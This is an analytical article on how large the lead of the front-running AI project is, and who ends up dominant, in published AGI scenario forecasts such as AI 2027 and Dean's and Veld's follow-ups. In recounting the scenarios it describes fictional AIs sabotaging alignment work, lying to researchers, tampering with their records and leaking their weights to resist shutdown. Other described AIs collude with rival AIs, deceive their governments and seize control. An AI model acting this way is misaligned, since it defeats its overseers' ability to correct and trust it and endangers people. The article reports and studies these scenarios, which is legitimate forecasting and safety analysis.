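# Lead sizes and odds of dominance in published AGI scenario forecasts

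## What a lead is and which forecasts state one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Some forecasts of its arrival come from surveys, which report the spread of many people's answers to the same question. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which combine many people's bets or estimates into one running probability. In both cases, each answer addresses a single question. For example, in 2018 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo entered a 30% probability on the site Metaculus that machines would reach parity with human intelligence by 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His estimate doesn't cover which company would get there first or how its rivals would respond.

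A scenario forecast is a dated narrative of how AI development could go, which its authors offer as a plausible or most likely path. They have to decide who does what in which month and how everyone else responds, so their answers must at least be consistent. One of those decisions is how far ahead the leading project is. This lead matters because once AI speeds up AI research, a project that is a few months ahead may become able to dictate to everyone else. It may also have a few months to use for safety work, which a project with a close rival does not have.

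### The scenarios and their authors

The best-known scenario forecast is *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it readable. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own coding early in 2027. China steals the weights (the trained parameters) of one of OpenBrain's models for DeepCent, the leading Chinese project. By autumn, OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that their newest AI is working against them, and the company has to decide whether to stop. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on at nearly full speed and its AI eventually takes over. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back and builds a safer system, and a committee from the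 company and the government stays in charge.

The authors wrote the story period by period, then threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the events in the roles of companies and governments. Five supplements on the AI Futures Project's *Research* page give the reasoning on compute, timelines, takeoff (the transition from AIs that code better than people to AIs that do everything better), AI goals and security.

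Kokotajlo had been writing about leads for years by then. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that one project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even if AI progress is fairly gradual. He withdrew a central part of that argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). In August 2021 he also published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story for 2022 to 2026 and the direct predecessor of AI 2027.

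Members of the same group have since written several scenarios. Romeo Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) presents his mainline scenario, which he wrote over three Sundays and describes as not very well researched. Steven Veld, a trainee who worked with the group, wrote *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which several AI projects stay in contention. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes itself as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments hold superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040. Any lead in that scenario is therefore part of a plan, though one that *AI 2040* presents as plausible enough to aim for.

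On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project names three scenarios from outside the group, *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, as the kind of alternative scenario it would pay $2,500 for. At the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios, ranging from a plateau in capabilities to a rapid takeoff, and declined to predict any one of them, so a lead in one of the five is hypothetical rather than a best guess. The *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, another scenario, draws heavily on the compute projections behind AI 2027, so any agreement between the two on who has how many chips is not independent evidence.

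### Measuring a lead

A lead is the calendar time the second project needs to reach the first project's current level. For the second project, the same gap is a lag. If Company A can do something in July that Company B can't do until October, A leads by three months.

In 2021, Kokotajlo acknowledged that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In his toy model, projects discover ideas, keep them or share them, and make new discoveries at a rate proportional to the ideas they can use. Suppose that every project keeps all its ideas to itself and that its stock of ideas grows by 10% a month. If project A has 121 ideas and project B has 100, B is two months behind. When both stocks have doubled, A has 242 ideas and B has 200. A's lead has grown from 21 ideas to 42, but B is still two months behind. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, where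 the distance between them grows while the time between them stays the same.

If the projects share most of their discoveries, the leader does worse. Its 21 private ideas give it a lead of about two months when each project gains ten ideas a month, but about six days when each gains a hundred. The leader therefore needs more and more private ideas to keep the same lead in calendar time as the whole field speeds up.

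Comparing leads at different speeds of AI progress requires a measure of that speed. AI 2027 uses the AI R&D progress multiplier, which measures how many times faster a project makes algorithmic progress with its AIs than it would without them. At a multiplier of 1.5, the scenario's figure for early 2026, a project makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier already accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to finish. It covers only algorithms, meaning better methods for turning computing power into performance. AI 2027 attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its ordinary rate. By that estimate, a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. A high multiplier also does not last indefinitely. If human researchers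 would have hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, AIs working at 100 times the pace would hit them after 18 to 37 days.

The multiplier can be used to convert a lead into ordinary research time, which is the time a project without AI help would need to make the algorithmic progress that separates the follower from the leader. Two leads that are both given as three months can differ greatly on this measure. A follower that needs three months to catch up is a year behind in ordinary research time if it works at a multiplier of 4, but only three months behind if it works at a multiplier of 1.

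A leader can also burn its lead, which means slowing down, usually for safety, and letting others get closer. A leader three months ahead of a rival whose pace doesn't change can stop work for at most three months before the rival catches up.

Compute share is the fraction of the world's AI-relevant computing power that a project or country controls. In its *Compute Forecast*, the AI Futures Project expected the two or three largest AI companies to have 15–20% each by the end of 2027, up from 5–10% when the forecast was published, and China as a whole to stay at around 12%. A company's share depends on whether "controls" means owns or uses. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, Epoch AI counts what each developer rents or uses, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, while Google rents out a large part of the computing power it owns, which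 its own AI lab cannot use.

### Dominance and decisive strategic advantage

Dominance means that one project, state or AI system can decide the outcome for all the others. A decisive strategic advantage is an advantage large enough for its holder to take complete control if it chooses. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains the second term with nuclear weapons. A country that has them a year before its rival can use that year to attack and win, or it can wait and live through a Cold War. The United States had this advantage but did not use it. In 2019, Kokotajlo drew the same distinction between being able to take over and doing so. For example, a project in control of its AI might instead use its strength to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

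In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the American side achieves dominance but may not have a decisive strategic advantage. China has a superintelligent AI of its own by then, but it is weaker and has less computing power. According to the AI Futures Project's *Summary*, the American side can therefore strike a favourable deal, in which the Chinese AI gets some resources in deep space in return for cooperating now. This counts as dominance because the Americans largely decide how things turn out, even though they make a deal with their rival instead of crushing it. They would have a decisive strategic advantage only if they could have crushed it without unacceptable losses.

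The developer of the winning system may not be the one who dominates. In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI dominates, and OpenBrain's staff lose control along with everyone else.

### Companies, countries and models held back

People use the word "lead" for three different gaps, and a figure for one of them is no guide to the others.

A lead can be between companies or between countries. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it. The lead between countries depends only on the best project in each. The two leads can change separately. When China steals OpenBrain's model, the American lead over China shrinks overnight, but OpenBrain's lead over its American competitors stays the same. The two also have different consequences. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety, Lifland said that a close race between American companies could increase the pressure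 to hurry, since the companies don't trust each other either, but could also make it less likely that one group ends up with all the power. He added that if the government has a favourite, that company could probably crush competitors whose models are nearly as good.

The third gap is between what a company has released and what it is running in-house. Suppose Company A finishes a model in January and releases it in June, while Company B finishes an equally good one in April and releases it the same day. B looks two months ahead by release dates, but A is three months ahead, so anyone who follows only public models will get both the order and the size of the gap wrong. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's internal models are at least a few months ahead of what outsiders can see for much of the story, and the AI Futures Project thought the public was already months behind when the scenario came out. Lifland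 told AXRP that he would expect a smaller gap in a closer race. So a larger company lead is probably harder for outsiders to measure, and a dominant company's lead would be the hardest.

### Why a narrated number is not a probability

A story gives the lead as a single value, such as three months, because the next event in the plot depends on it. A survey answer can also give a probability, as in "three months, 40% likely."

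A story can be improbable even when its author picks the most likely value at every step. If a story has five independent steps with two possible outcomes each, and the author always picks the outcome with a 70% chance, the chance that all five come true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. This is still the most likely single path. Each path that differs in exactly one step has a chance of only about 7%, but there are five such paths, with a combined chance of about 36%, so the story is about twice as likely to have exactly one step wrong as to have none wrong. Real steps are rarely independent (faster research might bring both an earlier AGI and a longer lead), which can raise the chance of the whole path, but never above the chance of its least likely step.

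Picking the most likely event at each step can also make a scenario too normal, as Lifland explained to AXRP. If some wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it most likely won't happen in any given month, so a story built this way will never include it. Yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. The authors tried to avoid this problem, but Lifland thinks they probably didn't go far enough.

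The authors were more confident in some of AI 2027's numbers than in others. They call the rise in capabilities over 2027 roughly their median guess, and think it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Lifland remembers the specific goals they gave the AI as maybe 10% or 20% likely. They wrote the race ending as what seemed most plausible to them, and the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control, so a lead in the slowdown ending is conditional on that outcome. OpenBrain's clear lead over its American competitors was partly out of date by publication. One company did seem to be ahead when the project began in early 2024, and the authors noticed the gap narrowing as they wrote, but they kept the lead because changing it would have affected the whole plot.

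The year in the title needs the most careful reading, because a modal value can differ from a median. The mode is the most likely value, while the median has half the probability on either side, and the two differ when one tail is longer. For example, an author might give a 15% chance to a lead of under two months, 30% to two to four months and 20% to four to six, with the remaining 35% spread thinly over longer leads. The most likely lead is then two to four months, but the median is between four and six. If this author writes a story with a three-month lead, the story uses the most likely range even though the author thinks the real lead will more likely than not be longer.

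The date in AI 2027 also differs from its authors' median forecasts. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been its authors' modal year for AGI at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. The group later put those medians at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 until early 2025. When it moved later, the authors didn't want to do the work of moving the whole story back a year.

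A model's median can differ from both the date in a scenario and a forecaster's own median. AI 2027 says OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the best engineer's coding work faster and more cheaply, in March 2027. Two versions of the group's timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for that milestone. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he gave some weight to the model being flawed or incomplete. The same people published all of these dates in the same month. When the group later published new forecasts, several newspapers compared the old modal year with the new medians, which made the forecasts appear to have changed more than they had.

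## The lead in AI 2027, month by month

AI 2027 covers 2027 month by month but states the size of the lead only a few times. Elsewhere, readers have to infer it from other details, such as which of OpenBrain's models a rival has matched and how fast each side's research is going. The table lists the leads, AI R&D progress multipliers and compute shares that the AI Futures Project gives for each date. A dash means there is no figure. After October 2027, each row belongs to one of the two endings.

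| Date in the story | Lag behind OpenBrain | AI R&D progress multiplier | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Other companies: 3–9 months | – | – |
| Early 2026 | – | OpenBrain: 1.5 | – |
| Mid-2026 | DeepCent: about 6 months | – | China: 12% |
| January 2027 | – | OpenBrain: 3 | – |
| February 2027 | DeepCent steals Agent-2 (no figure in months) | – | – |
| March 2027 | – | OpenBrain: 4 | – |
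| June 2027 | – | OpenBrain: 10 | – |
| July 2027 | Other American companies: about 6 months, judging by the models they release | – | – |
| August 2027 | DeepCent: 2 months | OpenBrain: 25; DeepCent: 10 | OpenBrain: 20%; all American companies: 70%; China: 10% |
| September 2027 | DeepCent: 2 months | OpenBrain: about 50 | – |
| October 2027 (branch point) | DeepCent: 2 months | – | – |
| Race ending, November 2027 | DeepCent: 3 months | – | – |
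| Slowdown ending, after the vote | – | OpenBrain: 70 with Agent-4, 20 with Safer-1 | – |
| Slowdown ending, November 2027 | DeepCent: catching up | – | OpenBrain: 50% |
| Slowdown ending, December 2027 | DeepCent: level | – | OpenBrain: 5 times DeepCent's |
| Slowdown ending, February 2028 | DeepCent: close behind | OpenBrain: 200; DeepCent: 150 | – |

### Before the theft

The range of three to nine months comes from an aside that introduces OpenBrain, and it covers all of the company's competitors together. The lead is much less steady when measured by public models. Early in 2026, several competitors' public models match or beat Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model a few months earlier. Someone who watched only the releases might think the race was level at that point. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, a better model it was already using internally to make algorithmic progress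 50% faster. Late in 2026 the others seem to be catching up again, until OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much.

In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. In a note, the AI Futures Project compares this lag with the gap between DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 in early 2025. China is short of compute, and its domestic chips are about three years behind the best Taiwanese ones. China's leader responds by starting to nationalise AI research. A collective led by DeepCent soon uses almost half of the country's AI compute, and most new chips go to a single protected site at a nuclear power plant.

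This helps with compute, but China is still falling behind on algorithms, because its models are weaker and so help its researchers less. A steady lag of six months would therefore be worse for China in 2027 than in 2026. If DeepCent had followed OpenBrain's path six months behind, in August 2027 it would have been where OpenBrain was in February, with a multiplier of about 3 compared with OpenBrain's 25.

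Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal a model's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. The leadership decides not to take Agent-1 at once and waits for a better model, though that one may be harder to steal.

### From six months to two

OpenBrain's next model, Agent-2, can triple the company's pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain shows it to the government in February 2027, and China steals it soon afterwards. The theft briefly cuts DeepCent's lag in models to almost zero, but DeepCent still has to get Agent-2 running efficiently on its own hardware, and OpenBrain keeps training its copy every day. The United States tries to sabotage DeepCent with cyberattacks, but they do no serious immediate damage. Lifland told AXRP that China had been well behind before the theft, and that the arms race intensified afterwards because the gap was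 smaller.

By August, DeepCent is two months behind. This matches the multipliers, since DeepCent reaches 10 in August and OpenBrain reached it in June. Starting from the same model in February, OpenBrain took about four months to reach 10 and DeepCent took about six. The AI Futures Project attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to a shortage of compute. OpenBrain alone has twice as much compute as China, and American companies together have seven times as much as China. China's only advantage is that almost all of its compute goes to one project.

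DeepCent's multiplier of 10 fits less well, because the company apparently reaches it with a further-trained version of the stolen Agent-2, while OpenBrain reached it with Agent-3. Espionage may account for some of the difference, because Chinese spies were also passing on algorithmic secrets until the Americans caught the last one in August.

The theft also changes who is in second place. In July, the trailing American companies release AIs that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. They are therefore about six months behind, in the middle of the original range of three to nine. The real gap may be smaller, because this compares their released models with one that OpenBrain kept in-house. Still, six months is a lot at this speed. If each of OpenBrain's multipliers holds until the next one in the table, the company made 28 months of ordinary algorithmic progress between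 the start of January and the end of June. The other American companies see that they can no longer compete and ask for regulations to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain has enough support from the President to prevent this.

So by August the world's second-best project is probably Chinese, and it may be several months ahead of the third. This matters at the branch point because, if OpenBrain stops, no other American company is close enough to keep the United States in front. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American competitors, while DeepCent is more than six months behind. If OpenBrain stopped in that scenario, another American company would overtake it first.

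### The same two months at a higher speed

DeepCent is still two months behind in September and October, but the technical gap keeps growing. OpenBrain's research multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, so its two-month lead in August equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary research. By September the multiplier is about 50, so the two months before the branch point contain at least 50 months of ordinary research, or more than four years. The multiplier doesn't apply to hardware, where a two-month lead still equals two months of ordinary progress.

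If DeepCent kept working at a multiplier of 10, 50 months of research would take it five months, and it could not stay within two months of OpenBrain. It must have sped up too, to roughly OpenBrain's August multiplier of 25. The constant lag therefore assumes that DeepCent speeds up as much as OpenBrain did, two months later, with half the compute and without another stolen model. That assumption is generous, and in its August section AI 2027 says the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink, because the United States has just tightened its export controls again.

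### The argument against pausing

In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4, its newest model, is working against them. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover. The researchers want to stop using Agent-4 until they know more, and bring back Agent-3 to design a new system that people can understand, even if the new system is less capable.

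Company leaders are interested but object that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is just two months behind. They fear that if OpenBrain paused alone, China could take the lead and with it control over the future. When a whistleblower leaks the team's memo in October, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of its own people and company leaders, and the committee hears the same objections. Opponents of a slowdown see only two ways to slow down without losing the lead, and they consider both extreme and unlikely. The government could sabotage DeepCent, which would probably require physical attacks on its data centres, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, OpenBrain's chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed.

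This argument depends largely on the size of the lead. If DeepCent were six months behind, as it was in mid-2026, OpenBrain could pause for the two months the safety team might need and still be four months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same pause would use up the whole lead. Without the February theft, China would probably have been more than six months behind by October, since its algorithms were already falling behind, and the safety team's request would have looked less damaging.

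Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months of slowing down weren't enough to solve alignment. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to make. Even in the published ending, he said, the people in charge cannot be very confident that things will go well.

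The argument also assumes that DeepCent would carry on while OpenBrain stopped. But in August China is already interested in an arms control treaty because it is afraid of losing, and its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. In October it joins other countries in demanding a pause. China might still have cheated or backed out, and a treaty would have needed a way to check data centres on both sides. But the Americans face this choice at the branch point partly because they did not negotiate earlier.

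*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* objects that the race with DeepCent rhetorically crowds out any possibility of focusing on safety. A commenter, S.K., replies there that whether the first superintelligence is aligned matters more than who builds it. If the American companies all disappeared, DeepCent would probably still automate AI research and might end up with a misaligned system of its own. This reply also weakens the argument that OpenBrain's leaders make, because handing China the lead would give it control over the future only if it could control its AI, which it can't in either ending.

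### The race ending

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes and the warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is still misaligned. It designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's.

DeepCent falls to three months behind in November, the last lag AI 2027 gives in this ending. China is desperate for both sides to slow down. Its leader knows that the United States could soon be able to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their own evidence of misalignment. He offers concessions that China has never offered before. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while America is winning, and he agrees with them. A month earlier, the argument for continuing was that the lead was too small to risk, so it is hard to see what lead would have persuaded these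 people to stop.

OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Agent-5, by December 2027. DeepCent-2 is mildly superhuman in early 2028, which suggests DeepCent is still only months behind. DeepCent-2 recognizes what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same in Agent-5's position, and the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs direct the construction of factories, and by 2029 both have armies of drones and new missiles.

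At that point the AIs propose a way out, in which the two countries replace their AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1. The AIs of both sides will design it together, and each country will check that the other makes the switch. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, neither of which cares about people, though the governments believe it will want both countries to flourish. With no rival left, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 because humans are in the way of its expansion.

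OpenBrain never loses its lead in this ending, but the lead stops mattering once neither government controls its own AI.

### The slowdown ending

The other ending begins with the committee voting 6–4 the opposite way, a change of only two members' votes. According to the AI Futures Project, public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment decide the vote. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers and catches Agent-4 lying about its research. It then shuts Agent-4 down and trains a replacement, Safer-1, which has to think in plain English so that people can follow its reasoning.

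Switching from Agent-4 to Safer-1 slows OpenBrain a lot, because Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70 times and Safer-1 barely 20. OpenBrain had already reached 25 in August, so by this measure the switch sets it back by more than two months, roughly to where DeepCent should be by now. OpenBrain loses its two-month lead in about two months. The lead shrinks in November and is gone by December.

In November, as the lead disappears, the President negotiates with the heads of the other American AI companies. He then uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and have them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. The competitors' leaders agree not to resist in return for concessions, including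 a place in the combined project. The White House had drawn up this plan in August in case China threatened the American lead.

The government has in effect replaced a lead in time with an advantage in compute. Brilliant researchers at a company with fewer chips could once make up some of the difference with better ideas. Now AIs do all the AI research on both sides, and how much they get done depends heavily on how many chips they have. Both countries understand this. In December the two sides are equal in capability, but China expects to fall behind permanently and considers going to war if it can't get both sides to slow down. Diplomats discuss several kinds of agreement but don't reach one.

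DeepCent now faces the choice that OpenBrain faced in October. It suspects that its own model is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese leadership picks a quick alignment strategy that doesn't reduce performance much and hopes it will work, but it fails.

By February 2028, OpenBrain is slightly ahead again. Its new model, Safer-3, has a multiplier of 200, against 150 for DeepCent's. The ratio is 1.33, down from 2.5 in August, even though OpenBrain's compute advantage has grown from double to fivefold. The ratio probably fell partly because training safer models slowed OpenBrain down. American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. If the multiplier of 150 doesn't already include this slowdown, China's effective multiplier is about 90 and the real ratio is a little over 2.

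In April, OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4. AI 2027 gives no lead in months at this stage, but DeepCent is right behind. OpenBrain's alignment researchers can no longer keep up with the AIs that wrote most of the safety tests. Some of the researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent's closeness is again the reason not to slow down. This time the model happens to be aligned. Lifland agreed on AXRP that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should.

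The AIs negotiate the final settlement. In February, Safer-3 offered the President a choice between holding back, racing to crush China, and making a deal, and he chose to race. In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it doesn't care about China. The two AIs divide the resources of outer space according to their relative power, with most going to Safer-4. In return for a few extra percent, DeepCent-2 will also help Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells its own leaders that it has negotiated an ordinary peace treaty.

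As in the race ending, the AIs design a successor called Consensus-1 and hardware that can run nothing else. In this ending, Consensus-1's first priority is to enforce the agreement, even against later orders. Both countries replace their chips gradually and at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. Around 2030, the Chinese AI systems sabotage the suppression of pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup brings down the Chinese government. Most countries then join a world government that uses the United Nations name but is plainly under American control.

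### Who dominates

Neither ending is a simple victory for the project that was ahead.

In the race ending, the dominant party is Consensus-1, an AI system formed when Agent-5 merges with its rival, DeepCent-2, instead of defeating it. Agent-5 is the more powerful of the two for most of the story, and the merger doesn't look equal in its results. AI 2027 describes the Earth after the takeover as Agent-4's version of utopia, full of laboratories and data centres, and Agent-4 was OpenBrain's model. It seems fair to call this dominance by a fusion of two AIs in which the American one has the larger influence. Almost everyone is dead, so no government or company dominates at any level.

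In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that this merger would happen, because Agent-5 is so much more powerful than DeepCent's AI and negotiation between them would be difficult. If he is right, and Agent-5 could win a war with little loss, the race ending should finish with Agent-5 alone in control. *AI 2027* explains the merger by saying that neither AI wants a fight. That is plausible if DeepCent-2 can use the Chinese arsenal to do serious damage before it loses, because then Agent-5 may prefer to give up something rather than take the risk. The lag in months doesn't settle this, because a project three months behind in AI research may be hopelessly outclassed in planning a war and still have enough missiles to make one very destructive.

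The slowdown ending is easier to classify by country. The United States dominates, because it ends up directing a world government and China's rulers lose power. But the bargain that gets it there leaves the weaker AI with part of space, and Consensus-1 would stop the Americans from taking that part back. OpenBrain doesn't win as a company. By the time the lead returns, it has absorbed its competitors' compute and shares control with their chief executives and government officials, under a committee that includes the President.

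AI 2027 ends without settling which people will rule in the long run. In 2028 the Oversight Committee controls the AIs, but it lets both parties use them on roughly equal terms in the election. The AI Futures Project thinks this arrangement can't last, because the public will eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. The committee will then have to hand it over or use the AIs to subvert democracy, and the AI Futures Project considers both plausible. Some members might object to a power grab and warn Congress, while others might fear that if they gave up power, superintelligent investigators would uncover what they did to get it. AI 2027 suggests that by 2030 the committee's members probably know whether their hold on power is secure, even if no one outside can tell.

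## Leads in later and rival scenarios

AI 2027 combines a fast takeoff with one American company, OpenBrain, that is well ahead of its domestic rivals. In later scenarios, Romeo Dean slows the takeoff in one of his two branches, Steven Veld gives OpenBrain two close American rivals, and AI 2040 replaces the race with a deal between the United States and China.

| Scenario | Stated gap | In control at the end |
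|---|---|---|
| A 2032 Takeoff Story, fast branch | Two American companies are 2 months behind an American leader (no figure for China) | The leading company's AI |
| A 2032 Takeoff Story, slow branch | The United States is 4 months behind China | China's leaders, through an AI that shares their values |
| What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control? | January 2027: two American companies are 1 month behind OpenBrain, and DeepCent over 6 months. November: China is ahead. December: the United States is narrowly ahead | A US-led world government on Earth, while two misaligned AIs get three quarters of space |
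| AI 2040 | None under the deal, because both countries raise the limit on AI capabilities together | Human governments, with aligned AIs guarding the nuclear weapons |

### A slower path gives China time

Romeo Dean expects AI companies to spend the late 2020s in a "deployment race," in which they run short of training data and get more from their users. A company with 100 times as many users can collect 100 times as much feedback on what its AI agents get right and wrong. Once an app has about 100 million users, rivals can hardly catch up. By 2031, four American companies have won most of the market. Dean guesses that they will be Alphabet, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, but he doesn't say how many months separate them.

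China starts far behind because it can't make good chips. Dean estimates that in 2023 it was about 15 years behind the Dutch company ASML in lithography, the technology that prints circuits onto silicon. In his story, China triples its chip subsidies to $120 billion a year. Its engineers take ASML's machines apart, its companies hire ASML's former staff, and its hackers attack the company. The lag falls to 13 years in 2027 and eight in 2031. The West's quality-adjusted advantage in chip production falls from tenfold to twofold in six years. At that rate, China would catch up two and a half years later, in the second half of 2033.

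The story splits in January 2033, when an American company automates its coding. The two branches differ in how quickly AI progresses from there.

In the fast branch, the company's AI is already decent at judging which experiments are worth running, and within a month it can do all of the company's AI research. It soon helps invent algorithms that learn from about a thousandth as much data. Two other American companies automate their coding two months after the leader. China's spies can get the exact algorithms and code, but China can't easily repeat a training run that took over six months and used huge amounts of data from the company's users. The company also guards its model weights well until it deploys a model around the world. China therefore stays behind, though Dean doesn't say by how much.

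The leader then uses its lead to delay training its next AI, because it knows that its current ones are misaligned and wants to work out how to make an AI love humans. Dean gives the delay as one month in his heading and two in his text. Two months would equal the company's lead over its American competitors. By July, the company fears that competitors have found or stolen the new algorithms, and it goes ahead. Dean calls this situation Plan C, meaning that the leading company decides how fast to go and will give up its lead for safety, but no more than that. The delay isn't enough to make the new AI safe. The AI becomes superintelligent by the end of the summer and is fond of people for a while, as a child is fond of toys. It then loses interest, spreads through space and eventually dismantles the solar system.

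In the slow branch, superintelligence is about 18 months away when coding is automated. The main breakthrough is a way for AIs to learn on the job and pool what their copies have learned. AI projects then benefit from having many AIs at work, which helps China. Several companies in the US and China invent the method independently within a few months of the first company to do so.

In Dean's scenario, China takes the lead in early 2034. It has five times as many AI researchers as the United States, or twice as many after adjusting for quality. By 2032 it has 200 million robots to America's 40 million, and it uses them to build and run chip factories. By 2034, a Chinese company pays $500 for computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, while an American company pays $2,500. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that in AI 2027, China stays close by concentrating its chips in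 one project, while in Dean's scenario it also makes more chips.

Both governments respond with sabotage. The United States hacks Chinese data centres, and China blockades Taiwan, which cuts the American supply of new chips by 40%. The attacks slow both sides, so getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes almost two and a half years instead of 18 months. China reaches superintelligence in June 2035. In the two months before that, it can devote about half of its research effort to alignment.

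The United States is then only four months behind, but AIs already do China's AI research, and the new superintelligence is efficient enough to direct nearly a billion robots. The robot economy doubles every month, so it would grow sixteenfold in the time the Americans need to catch up. The superintelligence also sabotages American training runs to keep them from catching up. Once China has air defences that can stop nuclear missiles, the United States surrenders. China's leaders keep control of their AI, which is similar enough to earlier systems that ten years of safety research still applies. They take 90% of the galaxies (95% in Dean's summary) and give the rest to the people of other countries.

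Dean explains in a footnote why each branch has a different winner. A fast takeoff favours the United States because it starts with more compute, but it leaves little time to learn how to control the AI. A slow takeoff gives China time to catch up on chips and use its larger workforce, and it leaves more time for alignment. He doesn't think China is inherently better at preventing an AI takeover.

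This is a reasonable argument, but the result depends on when the takeoff starts as well as how fast it is. Chinese chip production is due to catch up in the second half of 2033. The fast branch reaches superintelligence at about that time, while the slow branch takes almost two years longer. If coding had been automated in 2036, China would already have been making more chips at the start of even a fast takeoff. A takeoff of two and a half years would have ended before China had the machines it needs if coding had been automated in 2027, as in AI 2027.

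Dean's figures also leave some doubt about whether China would be ahead by early 2034. China makes half as much compute as the West in 2031, then increases its output eightfold while the West increases its own fourfold, which makes their output equal. His spending figures are better for China. American companies spend two to three times as much on chips as Chinese companies do, but Chinese chips are five times cheaper, so China should get 1.7 to 2.5 times as much compute. Even then, the United States would already have chips running from years of earlier purchases.

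Dean has also become less confident about the story's lithography dates. After talking to experts, he put them at about his 30th percentile, which means he thinks China will probably take longer. A two-year delay would move the crossover to late 2035, after superintelligence arrives in the slow branch. China would then have to win with its robots, researchers and data while making fewer chips.

### Three American companies a month apart

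In the AI Futures Project's scenario about competing superhuman AIs, Steven Veld makes two main changes to AI 2027: OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. He keeps the original dates and the fast takeoff. He based the one-month lead on his reading of the market rather than on a model, because several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026 and he expected this to continue.

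The companies don't stay a month apart for long. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their AIs reason in a form people can't read, which makes the AIs more capable. Elaris keeps its AI's reasoning readable to catch bad behaviour. Although Elaris has more compute than its rivals, it falls further behind until it finds a safe way to copy them. Elaris uses 7% of its compute for safety and NeuroMorph uses 9%, compared with OpenBrain's 3%. By the summer OpenBrain's lead is growing, though Veld doesn't say how large it gets.

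China steals Agent-2 for DeepCent early in 2027, as in the original story. A second theft follows in the autumn. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its misalignment and shut it down, so it uses its role in OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers copy its weights. DeepCent's own AI is also misaligned, and the two AIs secretly agree to work together.

Meanwhile, the US government has OpenBrain's and Elaris's AIs test each other for misalignment. The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, but the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The shutdown leaves the United States without its best model just as China has gained a copy, and in early November China is ahead for the first time.

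The President then forces OpenBrain to sell most of its compute to Elaris, which has already merged with NeuroMorph. The merged company puts 20% of its compute into alignment and control, and the United States still regains a narrow lead by early December. Veld gives no figure in months for either change of lead.

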